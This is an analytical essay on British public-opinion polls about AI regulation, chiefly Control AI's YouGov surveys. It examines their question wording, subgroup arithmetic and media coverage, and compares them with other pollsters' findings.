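Control AI is a non-profit that campaigns for binding laws on the most powerful AI systems. It opposes building superintelligence until someone knows how to prove it is safe, and it wants to outlaw deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. YouGov polled 2,086 UK adults for the group on 18 and 19 October 2023, according to Control AI's *Poll Results*, and another 2,344 in January 2025. The table shows the share who supported each proposal, and the share who opposed it where Control AI published that figure.

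| Proposal | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers prove that AI is safe before release | – | 87% |
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% (5% opposed) | – |
| Hold companies liable for harm | 79% | 82% |
| Require the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models | – | 82% |
| Set up a global watchdog | 78% (8% opposed) | – |
| Monitor large clusters of computers | – | 76% |
| Stop AI from quickly becoming superhuman | 74% | 73% |
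| Make companies register large training runs | 74% (8% opposed) | – |
| Make the AI Safety Institute a regulator | – | 74% |
| License AI development | – | 71% |
| Ban AI that can improve itself | – | 63% |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI by international treaty | 60% | – |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI by law | – | 60% |
| Slow the growth of AI capabilities | 57% (24% opposed) | – |

Support was lowest for the proposals that would restrict AI most. Of the proposals with published opposition figures, slowing AI down drew by far the most opposition. Control AI gave no opposition figure for the treaty, but a nearly identical American question, quoted in PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, got 49% support and 20% opposition, so a fair number of British respondents may have opposed the treaty too.

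The two 60% figures come from different questions. The 2023 question proposed a treaty, which would also bind other countries, and the 2025 question proposed a British law. Someone could support one and oppose the other, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same. Control AI also reports that 60% in 2023 wanted public policy to prevent superhuman AI, which sounds closer to the 2025 proposal, but this may be the treaty result in other words. Support for the two proposals that look alike in both polls, on company liability and on stopping AI from quickly becoming superhuman, changed by only 3 points and 1 point.

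### Do Control AI's figures add up?

In the 2023 summary, support for the treaty was 60% overall, 60% among people who voted Remain in the referendum on leaving the European Union and 69% among Leave voters. These figures can all be right if people who did neither were much less supportive. In a typical British sample from August 2023, YouGov (2023) counted 748 Remain voters and 790 Leave voters out of 2,122, or 35.2% and 37.2%, leaving 27.5% in neither group. If the October sample had about the same make-up, support among everyone else was (0.60 − 0.352 × 0.60 − 0.372 × 0.69) / 0.275, or about 48%.

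Support for the watchdog followed the same pattern. It was 85% among Remain voters, 81% among Leave voters and 78% overall, which implies about 65% among everyone else. On both questions, people who had not voted in the referendum, including those too young to vote in 2016, were 17 or 18 points less supportive than those who had. This gap may reflect more "don't know" answers rather than more opposition. The figures are consistent, but Control AI's headline about "British voters" describes a more supportive group than the adults YouGov surveyed.

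Control AI says that how people voted in the referendum doesn't strongly predict their support for international rules. That holds for the watchdog, but support for the treaty was 9 points higher among Leave voters than Remain voters, which is more than the margin of error of about 5 points. The summary also wrongly dates the referendum to 2017, and it says that 12% have "much or little trust" in technology bosses, even though elsewhere it counts people with little trust as distrustful.

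The evidence is stronger for its claim that support crosses party lines. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted to stop AI from rapidly becoming superhuman. Research reviewed by NatCen (2025) suggests that conservatives in the United States tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. British Conservatives don't seem to share that objection.

### Can people have a view on training runs?

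Respondents could support a proposal, oppose it or say they didn't know. But according to Control AI's descriptions, nearly all the questions presented a proposal without any argument against it, which encourages people to agree. Control AI describes one exception, from 2025, as comparing the "current unregulated approach" with a "government-supervised framework designed to prevent potential ...". If the question used similar language, it included an argument only for the framework.

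Many of the proposals were also unfamiliar. When YouGov asked about registering large training runs, 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. Control AI took the low number of don't-knows on such a technical question as a sign of strong support, but it could just as well mean that people answered without a settled opinion. In Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), a survey of 5,098 people, 59% said they knew only a little about AI, and 15% knew nothing about it or had never heard of it. Few such people can have had a view on training runs before being asked. Rethink Priorities, writing about its own American survey that year, worried that questions on such a novel subject might collect "pseudo-opinions" instead of meaningful attitudes.

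This objection has limits. People who know nothing about aircraft maintenance can still sincerely want planes inspected, and respondents who answered the question on training runs may have been expressing only a general wish for oversight. Support also varied between proposals. In 2025, it ranged from 87% for proof of safety to 60% for a ban on smarter-than-human AI. A habit of agreeing would raise both figures, so it can't explain the 27-point difference.

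### How much does wording change the answer?

YouGov does not appear to have asked Britons about pausing AI development. It did ask Americans in April 2023, shortly after an open letter had called for a pause of at least six months on some kinds of AI. Across three wordings of the question, 58% to 61% supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it. The wording that included a short argument against a pause got similar results to the others, with 60% in support and 21% opposed.

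Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans the same month. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, while Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed. The wording may not be the only reason, since 20% took a neutral position and the respondents came from Prolific, not YouGov's panel.

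On 3 April, YouGov (2023) had also asked 20,810 American adults a single question about a pause, which cited the thousand signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Responses split 41%, 28%, 9%, 4% and 18%. If these figures run from strong support to strong opposition, with "don't know" last, 69% supported a pause.

Support for much the same pause therefore varied by up to 18 points, but supporters always clearly outnumbered opponents. If British opinion is about as sensitive to the question asked, a different question could push support for slowing AI, or for banning smarter-than-human AI, below half. Support for a watchdog (78%) or for proof of safety (87%) would be much less likely to fall that far.

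### Do other surveys find the same majorities?

The main reply to these criticisms is that polls by other organisations also find majorities for regulation. Ipsos found that most people thought governments and technology companies were doing too little to regulate AI. Before the summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had found similar support for independent safety testing.

A probability sample helps to rule out the panel as the cause. For NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, researchers invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel in late 2024, and 3,513 took part. NatCen reports that 72% "support laws regulating AI use". The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the survey with the Alan Turing Institute. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion piece by one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's directors, instead describes the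 72% as people who thought laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

Parker's description is probably closer to the question. NatCen lists the 72% beside two other things that would make people more comfortable: a right to appeal to a human (65%) and information about how AI reaches decisions (61%). Someone could find laws reassuring without having considered their drawbacks, but few people who object to regulation would say that it makes them feel better. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that support isn't limited to people who join online panels. The 72% was also up 10 points from 2022–23. To make sure that AI is used safely, 58% favoured an independent regulator, compared with the 74% who backed that role for the AI Safety Institute in Control AI's poll.

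In its own study by English, Posthofen and colleagues, YouGov asked people in 12 countries, including Britain, whether it mattered more to have governments regulate effectively "even if this slows down the development of AI" or to let technology develop freely with less regulation. A majority in every country chose regulation. This is better evidence than most of the campaign polls because people had to choose between two positions, each with a drawback.

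The December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights produced a more lopsided result. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that 85% said the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. Support for laws was this high even though 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. The question presented two sides, but it had no obvious answer for people who thought existing laws were adequate, and it mentioned no drawbacks. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* lists the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, as the survey's partner.

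Diffusion argues that its 85% is "not an artefact of how you ask the question". It places the figure after results that rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 89% in late 2025. Only the 62% and 72% come from the same question, the one about comfort. The 89% comes from a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll about putting safety before speed. The results show that the majority for regulation doesn't depend on a single client or pollster, but they don't show that it grew from 62% to almost 90%.

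### What happens when regulation has a cost?

Mentioning some drawbacks barely reduces support. In that later Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 UK adults, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters accepted limits or bans on some uses for ethical or social reasons, even at the expense of economic gains. Asking people whether they agree with a statement may have raised these figures, and a delay to a product that doesn't exist yet is easy to accept.

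People in Britain find it harder to accept falling behind other countries. Dupont, Ali and colleagues' survey for Public First, *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), asked people to choose between developing AI responsibly, even if this meant countries like China taking the lead, and keeping the UK at the technological frontier. Only 43% chose responsible development, compared with 39% who chose the frontier, and the disagreement cut across political parties. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that looks forward to wide adoption of AI, published the results with its own foreword. Naming China in the question may have increased support for staying at the frontier.

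But the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants stronger regulation, got almost the same figure. Only 38% agreed that keeping pace with other countries mattered "even if this means lighter rules", and people's tendency to agree with survey statements should have raised that number. So nearly two in five people seem to put competition first, whichever side of the debate the pollster's client is on. Some of the remaining 62% will have been neutral or unsure rather than in favour of strict rules. The Public First result suggests that fewer than half the public would actively choose caution if it meant losing ground to China.

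In Diffusion's survey, people took the pro-regulation side by between three and seven to one on four policy choices, including copyright and child safety. They were nearly evenly divided on digital identity and on sharing NHS patient data with technology companies to improve services, where the gap was 7 points. Perhaps people weigh regulation more carefully when it might deny them better healthcare than when it mainly burdens companies.

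Public First also found that opinion depends on what would be banned. Banning new research into AI was the only policy it tested that more people called a bad idea than a good one. Yet only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading AI laboratories were aiming for it. A ban on smarter-than-human AI would in practice forbid some research, so its supporters might be less sure if they were told this in the question.

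On 19 February 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 4,668 British adults in a daily question which view of AI's development came closest to their own. The results were 79%, 8% and 13%, but the published figures don't show which answer each percentage belongs to. The 13% is probably "don't know". The other two figures could be about regulating AI or leaving it alone, or about developing it more slowly or faster, so the 79% can't count as support for any particular policy.

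### How the media and campaigners used the polls

The i, a national newspaper, covered the 2023 results. The Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group that was advertising in London for a pause, told its supporters that the poll showed "growing public support" for strict regulation (Campaign for AI Safety (2023)), but a single poll can't show growth. PauseAI, which organised a protest at Bletchley Park, later listed support for the treaty as "over 60%", though Control AI had reported 60%. Both errors are small and favour the campaigners' case.

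The 2025 poll went first to TIME magazine, which published it just before an international meeting on AI in Paris. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) named Control AI as the client, called it a non-profit focused on AI risks, and gave the sample size and dates. The article didn't print the full questions or say how many people opposed each proposal. It said that the vast majority of Britons were worried about the safety of new AI systems, but its figures were about support for laws and trust in technology bosses, and people can want a product tested for safety without being worried about it.

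Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* credited the results to "a YouGov poll" without naming the client, Control AI. *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, on the American technology site BGR, did name it. The BGR writer did not object to requiring proof of safety but called a ban futile, because other countries would keep developing the technology and some might do so in secret even if they had signed an agreement. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had raised that possibility.

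Control AI used its first poll to argue that neither main party risked alienating "a meaningful portion of its electorate" by adopting AI safety policies. This claim is plausible for a watchdog, which 8% opposed, but less so for slowing AI development, which 24% opposed. YouGov also didn't ask in these polls whether AI would change anyone's vote.

In 2025, Control AI paired its poll results with a statement by 16 parliamentarians from both main parties, who called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In the passage Perrigo quotes, they based their case on national and global security and economic growth rather than public opinion. Control AI's director, Andrea Miotti, did appeal to public opinion, telling TIME that the public wanted Labour to keep its promises. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.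 Parker reports that in late 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" on AI.
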